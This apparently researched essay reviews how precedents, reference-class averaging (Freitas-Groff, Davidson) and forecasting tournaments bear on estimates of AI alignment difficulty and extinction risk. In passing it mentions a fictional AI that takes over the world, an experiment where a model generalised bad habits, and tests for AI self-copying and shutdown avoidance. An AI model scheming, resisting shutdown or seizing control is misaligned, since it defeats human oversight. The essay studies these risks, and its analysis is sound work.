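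A review of *IABIED* argues that alchemy is the wrong comparison because alignment researchers, unlike alchemists, don't fail consistently. The review compares them to people trying to build an army that won't stage a coup. Tests suggest that the soldiers will usually obey, but it is hard to know whether they will in situations the tests didn't cover. This comparison fits current models better than alchemy does. But army recruits already have human loyalties, and armies have still staged many coups.

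Fusion power has developed slowly even though researchers understand the basic science. Physicists worked out in the 1930s how stars fuse hydrogen, and have been trying to build a fusion power plant since the 1950s. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of energy from a fuel pellet by hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid.

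Both pessimists and optimists can cite fusion, for the seventy years of work or for the result. For alignment, it may matter more that fusion researchers can express their progress as a ratio and see how far they have to go. Alignment researchers have test scores, but no one knows what score on today's tests would mean that a superintelligence was safe. Fusion researchers can also take as long as they need, because nobody gets hurt if the plants arrive late, whereas alignment researchers need to finish before superintelligence arrives.

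### When the yardstick moves

A scale of difficulty based on famous problems changes when one of them is solved. In December 2025 Kraus called the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a fictional AI called Sable can solve it by the end of its training and goes on to take over the world. In November 2026 a proof found with the help of AI settled the hypothesis, and no takeover followed. The ability to solve it, which stood for extreme intelligence a year earlier, is now a much weaker indicator of how dangerous a system is.

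Experts can also misjudge how hard an open problem is. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof, first produced by an Anthropic model, that computers can solve two standard problems slightly faster than a pair of widely used assumptions allowed. Computer scientists had relied on those assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard.

*How hard a problem is alignment* treated P versus NP as open in early 2026. It is worth checking that the problem is still open before using it as a mark of extreme difficulty. If AI settled it, that would not make alignment easier, but "as hard as P versus NP" would then mean hard for people working without AI. For the same reason, curves that people drew on Olah's chart in different years may not be comparable.

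The mathematical results give optimists some evidence that AI will soon solve alignment as well, since they show that AI can find ideas that had escaped people for decades. However, mathematicians can check an AI's proof line by line, often with software, while an alignment method for a system cleverer than its overseers may allow no such check. *How hard a problem is alignment* suggests that capable AI could supply millions of person-years of research within a few years, but that people would still have to plan, supervise and verify it. Verification could then take up most of the remaining effort, which a person-year estimate based on Apollo would miss.

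### Evidence from alignment training

Researchers can directly study how far alignment training carries over to new situations, which is one of the things people use these comparisons to guess. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas of a quite different kind. Training on stories about AI behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

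Hubinger had suggested something similar six months earlier. In a previous experiment, Anthropic researchers had given a model documents describing a type of AI with several bad habits, then trained it to show some of them. The model picked up the others without further training. Hubinger hoped good traits would spread the same way, so that developers could train the traits they can check and the model would pick up the rest. The 2026 results fit that hope. Because he had stated it in advance, they are better evidence than a resemblance noticed afterwards.

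Later evidence from the same company was less encouraging. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that one kind of training failed to generalize. Together, the findings suggest that success depends heavily on the method, and that developers who train directly on a test can fool themselves about the result.

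For current models, these findings are more useful than historical cases involving boilers or gold. Developers can use experiments to decide whether to train on ethical advice or on copies of a test, and boilermakers' experience can't help with that choice. But Kutasov and colleagues studied models whose behaviour people could still judge. Like the historical cases, their experiments don't show how hard it is to align models whose behaviour people can't judge, although experimenters can narrow that gap by repeating the work on each more capable model.

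The wider debate in 2026 also depended on evidence from current models. Transformer notes that in 2019 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were among those debating whether AI could ever learn human values. Models then learned to infer these values from human writing, which removed one reason to expect alignment to be very hard. Garriga-Alonso thinks models now understand human values "fairly innately". Understanding a value is different from acting on it, but developers can at least refer to ideas such as honesty without defining them from scratch.

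Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of using AI to help oversee stronger AI had worked better than he expected. He also expects many methods to start failing once models far exceed human ability. Hubinger holds roughly the same position. It supports giving some probability to alignment being as hard as building the steam engine, and a good deal to it being as hard as the Apollo program.

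Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that international coordination and a large investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Russell has said that companies would need to make AI millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Apollo is a useful precedent because the US government's decision to pay for it brought a Moon landing much sooner than expected, not because of its technical difficulty. *How hard a problem is alignment* puts its cost at about $200 billion in today's money, and notes that in 1954, fifteen years before the landing, most informed observers would have thought one was decades or generations away.

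## Estimates that combine many reference classes

Forecasters who can't choose between precedents sometimes derive an estimate from each one and average the results. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff did this for the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he knew of no earlier attempt. The study won a second prize of $37,500 in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, and Pope's essay on human evolution won a first prize.

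Freitas-Groff estimated how likely AGI is to cause human extinction by 2070, and what share of the resources now available to people AGI will control. Neither is quite the same as a failure of alignment, because people could lose all power to a misaligned AI and still survive, and an aligned AI could run much of the economy on people's behalf.

His estimates for extinction ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means of about 0.03% to 4% depending on the averaging method. His estimates for control ranged from 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% to 26%.

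### Where the numbers come from

The class with the most weight was newly dominant species. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals such as mammoths) died out soon after humans arrived. But other clever animals have done nothing similar, so Freitas-Groff also divided the 50% by the eight species of great ape, which gives 6.25%, and by roughly 450 species of primate, which gives 0.11%. He also included invasive mammals, where each predator that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores had no effect. He acknowledged that hunting and disease may have little to do with how an AI would cause harm.

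He then had to convert from the timescale of human history, which spans thousands of years, to fifty years of AGI. He gave half the weight to the assumption that AGI would act no faster than early humans did, which makes the fifty-year risk roughly zero. He gave the other half to the assumption that AGI would perform as much computation in fifty years as humanity did while the megafauna were dying out.

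Estimates for known extinction threats, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons, were far lower. The highest was 0.056% over fifty years for bioterrorism, based on extrapolating the pattern of past attacks to 8 billion deaths. These figures may be too low for AGI, because an AGI might try to kill people and an asteroid can't. They may also be too high, because scientists have examined these threats more thoroughly than they have examined AI.

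Governments and corporations are in some ways more intelligent than any one person, so Freitas-Groff used them to estimate how much control a more intelligent entity might have. US government spending, for example, is about 44% of the country's output. The comparison is difficult because these organisations consist of people, who often hand over resources willingly, and because it is hard to say which resources belong to the organisation.

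He thought current AI systems were almost useless for estimating the probability of extinction. A public database recorded at most a few dozen incidents in which AI had killed people. He fitted several probability curves to the deaths, but none passed a test of fit. Some gave an annual chance of zero for 8 billion deaths, and another gave about 1 in 10,000. For control, he extended forecasts of how much work machines could automate.

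Product defects gave a very wide range. Makers recall 58.5% of car models within fifty years, but he estimated the chance of dying from contaminated meat at about 2 in 10 billion. The first number is nearly three billion times the second, and it is unclear which kind of defect a misaligned AI would resemble.

The last class, past inventions, involves a calculation that comes later. These are his fifty-year means for each class.

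| Class | Extinction, arithmetic | Extinction, geometric | Control, arithmetic | Control, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 6.69% | 0.524% | 5.99% | 0.014% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | 0.0004% | – | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | – | 20% | 29.4% |
| Past inventions | 3.94% | 2.78% | 13.7% | 9.2% |
| Current AI systems | 0.07% | 0.14% | 30.5% | 55.8% |
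| Product defects | 2.29% | 0.06% | – | – |
| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.03% | 15.7% | 25.8% |

The study is rough by its own description, and some of its numbers conflict. The detailed section on species gives means of 8.24% and 0.907% instead of 6.69% and 0.524%. The 30.5% for current AI systems is supposedly an average, but the smallest of the estimates averaged is 34.3%.

The 25.8% at the bottom right, the source of the "26%" in the headline, is more doubtful. It covers fifty years, so it should fall roughly between the equivalent means for the first ten years (0.8%) and the whole future (3.3%). It is probably a mistake, and the intended number may be only 1–3%. The estimate for control would still be well above the estimate for extinction by either method of averaging, which was the result that surprised Freitas-Groff most.

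### Counting dangerous inventions

No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed base rate is zero. But zero can't be the right estimate after only a few cases, just as three dry days in a new country don't prove that it never rains there. Statisticians handle this by starting with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown rate, and updating it with the observed cases.

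A Beta(a, b) prior works as if one had already seen a extinctions and b survivals. After n real inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next invention is

a/(a + b + n).

Freitas-Groff set both a and b to 0.5, a standard choice for someone with no other information, which makes the estimate 0.5/(n + 1). To find n, he went through a timeline of historic inventions and counted those for which he could imagine a story ending in something like extinction. He also counted broad categories of such inventions. For a third count, he took the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly call extinction risks and applied it to past technologies. He didn't report the counts, but they can be calculated from his results.

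| What he counted | Implied n | Estimate | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single inventions | 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| Categories of invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Inventions, from today's share | About 7 | 6.3% | 49% |

The last column is the extinction risk per invention at which people would have had only a 1% chance of surviving all n inventions, or 1 − 0.01^(1/n). Even after 81 harmless inventions, the next one could still carry a risk of about 5%.

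The estimate varies tenfold depending on counting choices, such as whether two related weapons are one case or two. It also depends on the prior. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, another common choice, the formula becomes 1/(n + 2), which gives 1.2% for 81 inventions and 11% for seven. Both priors imply that the first dangerous invention had a 50% chance of killing everyone. Freitas-Groff thought this made his estimates too high and suggested treating them as an upper bound. However, the record may be less reassuring than the formula implies, for the same reason that a record of failed doomsday prophecies is.

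### An earlier forecast of when AGI will arrive

Tom Davidson (2021) had already addressed the problem of the 50% starting point in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He asked when researchers would build AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains that his model treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success.

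Research on AI began in earnest in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 failed trials. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66, and the chance of at least one success in the sixteen years to 2036 is

1 − (65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81) = 1 − 65/81, or about 20%.

But the same prior gives a 91% chance that researchers would have built AGI within ten years of starting, which is unreasonably high for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% chance of success on the first trial with a much lower one, 1/N. In his preferred version, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(N + n). If N is 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%.

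He used four reference classes to choose N:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and after allowing for having picked successes he estimated a first-trial probability of 1/300.
- Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. If each had a high chance of success, the world would soon be full of transformative inventions, so he set an upper limit of 1/100.
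- Inventions that transformed work and society. These are so rare that AGI's chance should be below 1/130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians resolved about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year.

Davidson had the best data on conjectures but thought them the least relevant class. He considered the ambitious technologies most relevant, though his list of them was short and contained only successes. He called all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100.

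The estimate also depended on what he counted as a trial. His central estimate for 2036 was 4% when he defined trials by calendar years, 8% when he used growth in the total work done by AI researchers, and 15% when he used growth in the computing power behind the largest AI systems. Overall, he estimated 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1–18%, and 20% by 2100.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's explanation, called the framework useless because there is no clear "first trial" at building AGI. Davidson had conceded that a constant chance of success is unrealistic. He also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades these models gave yearly chances within a factor of two of his own. That partly answers the objection, but the first-trial probability still rests mostly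 on judgment.

Nobody can score the 2036 forecast yet, but 8% now looks low. Davidson's cautious assumption was that the largest training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, and Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had already cost more than that. The yearly rate for conjectures was based on human mathematicians and probably no longer holds now that AI also settles open problems.

The framework cannot use progress in AI as evidence that AGI is near, because Davidson deliberately left out all information about how close researchers are to building it. If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar-year version only adds six more failures and lowers the chance of AGI in the remaining ten years to 2.6%. This would be reasonable for someone who had heard nothing about AI since 1956 except that AGI didn't exist, but few people are in that position.

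His method also shows that the estimate from inventions depends heavily on the starting belief. If someone initially thinks the first dangerous invention had a 1 in 300 chance of causing extinction, instead of 1 in 2, the estimate is 1/381 (0.26%) after 81 harmless inventions and 1/307 (0.33%) after seven. The starting belief then determines nearly the whole answer, so it hardly matters how inventions are counted.

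### Two ways to average

The gap between 0.03% and 4% for extinction comes from the choice of mean. Freitas-Groff took both the arithmetic mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of their odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a 10% chance has odds of 1/9. To combine n estimates with the geometric mean, a forecaster multiplies their odds, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability.

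*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put a claim at 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities is 5.5%. The corresponding odds are 1/99 and 1/9, and their geometric mean is about 1/30, which is a probability of 3.2%.

The gap grows when the estimates are further apart. The 50% for megafauna and the 0.11% that comes from dividing it by 450 have an arithmetic mean of 25% and a geometric mean of about 3%. The arithmetic mean is correct if, for example, someone tosses a coin to choose between two bags and then draws a ball from the chosen bag. If half the balls in one bag are red and one in 900 is red in the other, the chance of drawing a red ball is 25%, and anyone who bet as if it were 3% would lose money on average.

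The geometric mean of odds suits cases where each forecaster has some evidence of their own. Suppose an outsider gives 10% and a well-informed insider gives 1 in 1,000. If the insider then learns something and lowers the estimate to 1 in 10,000, the arithmetic mean of the probabilities barely changes, from 5.05% to 5.005%. The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

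In *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (2021), Jaime Sevilla likewise recommends the geometric mean of odds for combining experts' overall views, partly because it did better in two large tests, and the arithmetic mean for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions. A reader asked how to combine extinction estimates that differed by many orders of magnitude because they came from fitting different curves to the same data. Sevilla preferred the arithmetic mean because he thought most of the uncertainty was about whether the worst outcomes were much more likely than they appeared, but the reader still preferred the median.

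The argument for the arithmetic mean is stronger in Freitas-Groff's case, because dividing the megafauna figure by eight and dividing it by 450 are rival assumptions about which animals AGI resembles, not estimates from two people with separate evidence. Given his classes and weights, that favours a figure near 4% over one near 0.03%. The same issue affects *Dissolving AI Risk*, which took a geometric mean over possible worlds to reach its headline figure of 1.6% for an AI catastrophe. Its arithmetic mean and median were both higher. A critic objected that the geometric mean is the wrong way to average across worlds, and the example of the two bags suggests that the critic was right.

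A single high estimate can dominate the arithmetic mean. Adding an absurd reference class with a 60% risk and 5% of the weight would raise the mean by about three percentage points.

Very low and very high values can both distort the geometric mean. A single estimate of zero makes the whole mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next lowest value, and the result depends partly on that value. A very high value can raise the mean substantially. One of his seven measures of how much governments and corporations control was the share of people who are citizens of some country, 99.9%, which is a strange measure of how much of someone's resources a government controls. The unweighted geometric mean of the seven is about 60%, but it drops to 34% if one leaves citizenship out.

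### The class that drives the answer

The arithmetic mean of about 4% depends mostly on the comparison with other species, which produces nearly all the high estimates of extinction. If that class had half the total weight, for instance, it would supply about 3.3 of the 3.75 percentage points. This mean would hardly change even if known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism, were ten times as likely as Freitas-Groff thought. The geometric mean of 0.03% also depends heavily on those threats, because their very low probabilities lower it sharply.

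Combining reference classes is most useful for showing which cases an estimate depends on. Freitas-Groff concluded that there is plenty of room for reference class tennis, and that percentage risks in the single or low double digits fit a wide range of precedents. A forecaster who wants a much higher number has to rely on what humans did to the megafauna, the only one of Freitas-Groff's comparisons with other species or past threats that gives a risk of extinction above 50%. People can then argue about that case instead of the average.

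There are good reasons to doubt both the 50% and the smaller figures he derived from it. Dividing by eight treats AGI as equally likely to behave like a human, a gorilla or an orangutan. But a superhuman AI would by definition be more capable than humans, so the other apes are weak evidence of how it would behave. Freitas-Groff noted that humans may be a special case because they are the most intelligent species, which could make the threat from AGI larger than the undivided figure. Joe Carlsmith has replied to this kind of argument that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

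The undivided figure is the share of large animal species that died out after a single species, humans, spread. It isn't a base rate in the usual sense, which would be the share of newly dominant species that wiped out their rivals. It would give the risk to humanity if humans were like a large animal picked at random. But humans, like rats, are far more numerous and widespread than mammoths were, and rats have done very well alongside people.

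A comparison within this class may be more informative than its average. In the Americas and Australia, where people arrived suddenly, 62–80% of megafauna died out, apparently because of them. In Africa and Eurasia, only 11–26% did. Freitas-Groff suggested that this difference parallels worries about AI improving very fast. It is some evidence that gradual change is easier to survive, although it comes from only a few continents, which also differed in climate.

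When Freitas-Groff posted *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader suggested adding other human species as a reference class. They lived much as *Homo sapiens* did, so they may have competed with it more directly than mammoths did. Freitas-Groff had looked into them and thought *Homo sapiens* might have caused the extinction of one species out of about 18, the Neanderthals. That would be 5.6%, close to his arithmetic mean for species. But climate change may have killed off most of the others, and some interbred with *Homo sapiens*, which he didn't count as extinction. He judged the evidence too unclear to include, though it led him to give other species more weight.

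Another reader worried that the low numbers would create a false sense of security, because the listed differences between AGI and the precedents were too large to ignore. Freitas-Groff had offered the estimates as starting points, and he wrote in the forum discussion that he rated both the chance of extinction and AI's importance higher. He also explained that AI "control" could include AI acting on people's instructions, and guessed that AI would erode human autonomy over roughly 10% of the future. He chose that figure as a rough midpoint between his estimates for extinction and control, and none of the six classes directly measures the erosion of autonomy.

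## How forecasts based on precedent have fared on AI

Many predictions about AI can already be checked, unlike estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070. AI usually progressed faster than forecasters expected. People with excellent records of predicting world events were often further off than AI specialists, though it is less clear that relying on precedent misled them.

### The tournament of 2022

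From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, forecasters with outstanding records in earlier contests such as the one in which Chang and colleagues tested training in comparison classes. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could revise their forecasts after discussion.

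The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved so far. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
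| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these results two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but the results surprised both groups. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have missed on all four questions, so the misses are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones.

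Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, overestimating its progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

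Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

Superforecasters had underestimated AI before. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), forecasters had thought scores as high as the first year's very unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that superforecasters missed by the widest margin. By the second year machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved,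 but superforecasters' were still too low. Repeating the error after a year of feedback suggests a problem with their approach rather than bad luck.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever these leaders promised within six months took six to eighteen months.

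| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
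| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most forecasters on both tests, but his forecasts were still much too low. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. He may have been too optimistic about revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026.

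Todd chose which forecasts to review, and other collections look less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, when the actual score was 40.7%. The survey's forecast was also about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking. Open Philanthropy found that an earlier set of forecasts had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers.

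AI 2027, the best-known aggressive forecast, predicted faster progress overall than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, by Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most forecasts underestimated what AI could do, but the fastest forecast was not always the most accurate.

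### Two forecasters look back

In November 2023 Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI with unusually conservative views on when advanced AI would arrive, took part in a published debate on the question. About a year and a half later, he told Barnett in a discussion of his forecasts that he had expected AI to take perhaps twice as long to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad as now seemed likely. He had also expected the leading companies to take about ten years to reach yearly revenue of $30–100 billion, but now expected them to do so in 2028 or 2029. Even the revised date was too late, since Anthropic alone was within that range by September 2026.

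Erdil had shortened his estimate for AI that could do any remote job from 40 years to 30. Barnett asked why he didn't go further, since someone whose forecast keeps moving in one direction can expect the next piece of news to move it the same way, and should make the change now. Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to show a bias. He also thought progress in mathematics was a poor guide to economic impact, because most jobs depend on common sense and on adapting plans, where AI had improved much less. That is a reasonable defence of a long timeline, but he considered revenue the most relevant measure and had twice forecast it too low.

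Kokotajlo's record is better. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story in which he guessed each year's events from those of the year before. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen training runs costing over $100 million, American restrictions on selling chips to China, models that write notes to themselves before answering, and AI assistants arriving in 2026. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly, and by his count billions do.

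He was wrong about several other things. Chip factories took longer to build than he had expected, and developers trained agents on coding, mathematics and web research instead of games such as Diplomacy. His largest error was predicting a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate systems for liberals and conservatives.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had worked out the next obvious step from existing technology and extended the growth in model size. This worked for his technology forecast, but extending a trend failed in his political one. In 2021 technology companies seemed to be moderating discussion in favour of the left, and he assumed they would continue with better tools, but several changed course. There is also a selection effect, because people reread the 2021 scenarios that came true and forget the others.

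### Whether precedent caused the misses

The tournament's teams wrote summaries of their reasoning, which are the best evidence on this. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* quotes many of them (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation). Superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system, one that could pass a long Turing test and several other tests, was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. One team explained that members with early dates were projecting from the impressive models of the past year or two, while those with late dates took "the long view", noting that people had made over-optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years.

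Other teams also cited failed predictions, including Ray Kurzweil's. One team used driverless cars as a precedent, because the first 90% of the work had taken about 10% of the effort, but it also pointed out that machine learning had recently been reaching milestones earlier than expected. Both sides were therefore using the track record of AI forecasts as a reference class. Those who counted decades of predictions about human-level AI found them too optimistic, while those who counted recent predictions about particular tasks found them too cautious. The recent record was the closer match for questions about test scores in 2024 or 2025.

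Some of the reasons for caution did not rest on precedent. One team made a causal argument that spending on the largest training runs could not keep growing at the same rate, because it would soon exceed the budgets of the biggest companies. And some precedents favoured earlier dates. One team, for example, cited Davidson's semi-informative priors.

A general belief in slow change doesn't fully explain these forecasts either, since the same forecasters expected too much progress in hydrogen and carbon capture. The summaries also describe whole teams, so they don't show whether the people who relied most on old failures made the worst forecasts. They do support the narrower conclusion that the long record of disappointment gave some participants a reason to discount a recent trend that turned out to be a better guide.

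Extending a trend is also an outside view, because it forecasts from past values, and it too requires choosing what to count. According to Epoch AI, the baseline FrontierMath score in the survey on 2025 was 2%, or 24% including OpenAI's new o3 model. A year later the score was 40.7%. Suppose someone then used simple rules to forecast the score at the end of 2026.

| Rule | Starting from 2% | Starting from 24% |
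|---|---|---|
| No change | 41% | 41% |
| Add the same number of percentage points again | 79% | 57% |
| Multiply the odds by the same factor again | 96% | 60% |

In the bottom row, starting from 2%, the odds rise from about 0.02 to 0.69, a factor of about 34. Multiplying by 34 again gives odds of about 23, or 96%. This forecast came closest, since the score was 94% by September 2026. But in December 2025, a sensible person could have defended any of the figures between 57% and 96%.

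Todd made a similar choice and got it wrong. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or return to the earlier, slower rate, so he often forecast something halfway between. He also hadn't realized that going from 10% to 20% on a test may take no more progress than going from 2% to 4%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

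Forecasts with the longest timelines have fared worst. Erdil told Barnett that before he knew much about AI, he would have relied on the outside view alone and put the median date for economic growth of 30% a year about 200 years away. Nobody can score that forecast yet, but he had abandoned it well before the 2023 debate. Kokotajlo observed that economists who distrusted anything without precedent would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history, anyone who predicted they would not live through an industrial revolution would have been right. Both are correct, because a rule of predicting little change can have an excellent average record and still fail on the most important question.

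### Why people with the same facts disagree

In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about the danger of AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were very concerned, all experts in the field. The two groups read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

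At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Some of this small change had little to do with the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

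Misunderstanding probably didn't cause the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

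Part of the disagreement was about precedents. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, so the rapid extinction of humanity seemed unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, the same comparison that produced most of Freitas-Groff's high estimates. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems doing something dangerous.

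Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants to look for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so most of the disagreement would remain.

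The project had only 22 participants, whom the researchers chose because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement suggested the concerned participants. The project can show how these two groups reasoned, but not how common their views are. The groups also differed in training and social circle, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap between them came from their precedents.

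In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the larger tournament had a similar result, with neither specialists nor superforecasters changing the other side's views much in four months. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. These findings should make the concerned side less confident, just as the benchmark results should make superforecasters less confident about the speed of AI progress.

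### From capabilities to alignment

The AI experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to both rapid progress on benchmarks and disaster. In the tournament, their median chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters. The experts' greater accuracy on the benchmarks doesn't show that they are right about the danger, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on long-term risk. That finding covers only 38 questions, many of them not about AI, so it doesn't rule out a connection, but nobody has yet shown one.

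The superforecasters and the AI experts seem to have disagreed about more than the speed of AI progress. In a survey after the tournament, reported by Hadshar, both groups estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that researchers would build artificial general intelligence by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. With the same assumption about timing, the superforecasters still thought extinction was much less likely than the experts did.

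AI company leaders' good forecasting record has the same limitation. They see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones, which helps them predict what AI will be able to do but helps much less in predicting whether a system smarter than its developers will be aligned. Optimists about alignment therefore can't cite the leaders' record on capabilities as support for their view, and neither can pessimists who expected rapid progress.

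The tournament's resolved AI questions were about benchmarks and other signs of progress, not about alignment. Kokotajlo's 2021 story contains one of the few older forecasts about alignment research that can be checked. He predicted that by 2025 researchers would be inventing situations in which an AI could seemingly profit from treachery, and that the results would be confusing and people would argue about them. Collier thought this had certainly happened. The prediction about researchers was good, but it did not cover whether the AI systems would turn out to be treacherous.

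## How to correct for selection and weigh several imperfect precedents

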